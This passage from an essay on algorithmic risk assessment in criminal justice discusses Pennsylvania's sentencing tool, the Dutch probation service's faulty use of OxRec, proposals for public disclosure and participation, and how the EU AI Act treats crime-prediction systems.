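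Public argument clearly succeeded here, since critics recognized that a definition was a choice and got the state to change it. But the compromise made the instrument harder to understand. A judge who sees "Additional Information" can't tell whether the defendant scored low or high, and so can't question the cut-off. One judge told Pruss that people knew the label came from "the risk tool" and might worry that the defendant was dangerous, though it could equally mean low risk. Ordering a report can also take 60 days or more, so following the recommendation could keep a low-risk defendant in jail longer.

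### OxRec's swapped formulas

The Dutch probation service's use of OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) shows the risk of relying on publication alone. In 2023 and 2024 the service used the tool about 43,500 times a year to help advise prosecutors and courts, aiming to make this advice as objective as possible. Although researchers had published the formula and all its weights in a scientific journal, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") in 2026 that the service had been running it incorrectly since 2018.

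The service's software had swapped two formulas, applying the one for prisoners to people outside prison and vice versa. This understated prisoners' risk and overstated everyone else's. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectorate compared the software's results with the intended ones across all possible combinations of answers, and included the effects of some of the service's other changes to the tool. It estimated that about 21% of assessments of general reoffending would have put the person in a different risk category. Two thirds of those errors made the risk look too low. For violent reoffending, about 6% of assessments would have put the person in a different category.

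The swapped formulas are a mistake rather than a concealed value judgment, since nobody would defend them. But they show that publishing a formula does not ensure that anyone checks how an agency uses it. A defence lawyer could have read the whole article and found nothing wrong, because the error was in the service's software. Probation officers could not easily have noticed it either, because they saw only the result, without the weights.

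Other features of OxRec were also choices. Its developers built it on records of Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the original formula gave people with a migration background a higher risk score. The Dutch service did not want to score people by ethnicity, but instead of refitting the formula without that factor, it gave everyone 30.75% of the points for a migration background, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. This slightly raised the scores of Dutch defendants with no migration background. The service also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness and changed the definitions of eleven of the thirteen factors. For example, "employed" originally meant having paid work, but in the Netherlands it could include volunteering or caring for one's children.

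In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck contested one of OxRec's choices, warning that its neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The responsible minister replied that the score selected people by social and economic status, not by race or origin. This describes what the score was meant to measure but doesn't answer the objection, because a measure of status can still disadvantage people from minorities. The inspectorate found that the service had taken no steps since then to measure or reduce possible discrimination. By the service's own account, the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average, which makes its use hard to justify.

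The justice ministry answered in *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament. The probation service had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn, and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026 while it worked on the remaining problems. The ministry regretted the errors but said that nobody could now establish whether they had changed probation officers' advice, still less a court's decision, because that advice always involved human judgment, which was supposed to protect people from a faulty score.

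### Opening the choices to the public

Eaglin describes three levels of opacity that a remedy has to address. Without transparency, people can't find out how developers built the tool or which tool a court uses. Without accessibility, the community can't understand the public information well enough to take part in the decision. Without interpretability, people can't tell why the tool gives a particular result or how officials will use it.

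This distinction explains why releasing more material may do little good. If every developer published its raw data, a statistician could learn a great deal, but a judge would learn almost nothing and a defendant labelled high risk would be no better able to reply. Most people would find it more useful to know where the data came from, which facts the tool scores, what counts as reoffending and why the developers chose that definition.

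Agencies could disclose most of this without publishing the formula, so a state need not settle every trade-secret dispute first. Eaglin suggests a state could demand the information before adopting a tool and reject any company that refuses. The state has the most bargaining power at that point. Loomis, by contrast, asked for the weights after a judge had sentenced him.

If Biddle is right that designing a model requires trade-offs, developers should also disclose the options they rejected and the drawbacks of each. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did some of this. Its researchers had found that a defendant's county was a strong predictor of reoffending, and the commission published a report on the effect of removing demographic factors. The commission later dropped county after public objections, although its staff had recommended keeping it. Readers of the report could see that fairness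 between counties would make predictions somewhat less accurate, and could decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

Eaglin proposes involving the public through comment periods, hearings with a vote on which tool to use, or laws that define recidivism for the purpose of prediction. These measures would slow development and might make the tools less accurate. She accepts both drawbacks because courts managed for a long time without these tools and a delay would give people time to think.

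Developers also worry that defendants will manipulate a formula they can read. This worry is reasonable for questions that defendants answer themselves, but much less so for the Public Safety Assessment. Defendants can't change their age or undo a conviction, and a defendant who attends every hearing to keep his score low is doing what the court wants.

Eaglin wants tools to reflect the values of the community where courts use them, but most voters will never receive a risk score, and many may fear crime more than wrongful detention. A vote could therefore produce a lower cut-off and more false positives. That cut-off would be public, but it might be no fairer to the people it affected. A public process needs to include people with experience of prison and to protect defendants, for example through a legal limit on what a score can justify.

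Independent validation can catch faults that public comment will miss, such as OxRec's swapped formulas, which no hearing would have revealed. But agencies have to test the software as well as the formula. OxRec's developer had tested the tool on Dutch data at the service's request. It ranked people less well than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75, and its estimates were too high, so the developer lowered them all. That study examined the formula, but the swap was in the service's own software. The inspectorate now wants the service to check its software after every change and to validate and refit the formula periodically.

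Even a competent outside audit can miss how people will use a tool. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed Pennsylvania's tool in 2019 and found an unacceptable number of false positives in its scale for violent crime. The commission then improved the tool by leaving that scale out. But according to Pruss, the audit included projections that assumed judges would always follow the tool, when in fact they hardly followed it.

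### "Objective and verifiable facts" in European law

The European Union's AI Act instead bans some predictions. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

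Agencies call risk scores objective, but the Act contrasts profiling with objective facts, which must be "directly linked" to criminal activity. A man's age, income and earlier arrests may all be verifiable, but they don't connect him to any particular new crime, whereas camera footage of him entering a burgled house does. A score built entirely from accurate records can therefore still count as profiling.

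The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The inspectorate at first thought OxRec looked like a prohibited system because it predicts offending by profiling. It concluded that the ban did not apply because a probation officer makes the final assessment and also uses other information. It instead classed OxRec as high-risk, which the Act allows under strict requirements. Most of those requirements will not apply to OxRec until August 2030 because the service was already using it.

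OxRec's legality under the Act therefore depends on the officer's independent judgment, which the service had done little to encourage. A training podcast told staff that their judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. Officers who disagreed with OxRec had to give reasons. Their final assessments matched its result in 78% of cases, though nobody can tell how often they would have agreed without seeing it. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own view and had to think less when they used it. Others said they still justified their assessments in full.

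The Act may also not cover simple instruments. The service uses three points-based scales, including Static-99R, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate considers that the Act does not apply to these scales because people devised their scoring rules, which means they are not AI systems. If so, the Act would probably not cover Burgess's twenty-one points either. Yet points-based scales depend on the same kinds of choices as more complex models.

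### Whether disclosure could make matters worse

Some critics think all these remedies address the wrong problem. Barabas and colleagues argue that the central ethical question about risk assessment is its purpose, more than its bias or accuracy. They would use statistics to understand what drives people into crime and which interventions help, instead of predicting what individuals will do. Green similarly fears that the tools lend legitimacy to imprisonment.

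Their argument implies that an agency could disclose every choice within an instrument and still treat the decision to use one as settled. Suppose a state publishes its weights, holds hearings on the cut-off and pays for an independent audit. Residents may debate whether a missed case is four or five times as bad as a false positive, and never ask whether a court should detain anyone because of a forecast. The instrument would then appear to have public approval, although residents had approved only its details.

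Pennsylvania gives this worry some support. Many of the people who testified wanted no instrument at all, rather than a better one, and the commission's staff admitted that there had been no public support for one from the start. But a 2010 law required the commission to produce an instrument, so the public could change the outcome and the display but could not refuse the instrument itself. It took a decade to produce and has had no measurable effect on sentencing. Pruss considers this a practical argument for abolishing such tools, since they use a lot of resources and have not been shown to do any good.

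Disclosure helps even these critics. Opponents of Pennsylvania's instrument could attack its use of arrests because the commission had disclosed it, and the disclosure gave them evidence against the instrument as well as ways to improve it. Abolishing an instrument also leaves judges to make their own predictions, which are usually harder to examine. That objection is weaker against Barabas and colleagues, who want courts to spend less effort on prediction of any kind. A court that reminds every defendant of his hearing, for instance, does not need to predict who will miss it.

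Disclosure is less likely to lend a risk tool false legitimacy if people can still reject the tool. A legislature could decide whether it wants risk scores in sentencing at all before it orders anyone to build an instrument. Eaglin notes that North Carolina's sentencing commission considered a risk tool and declined to endorse its use at sentencing, although it supported risk assessment at other stages, such as planning a person's supervision.
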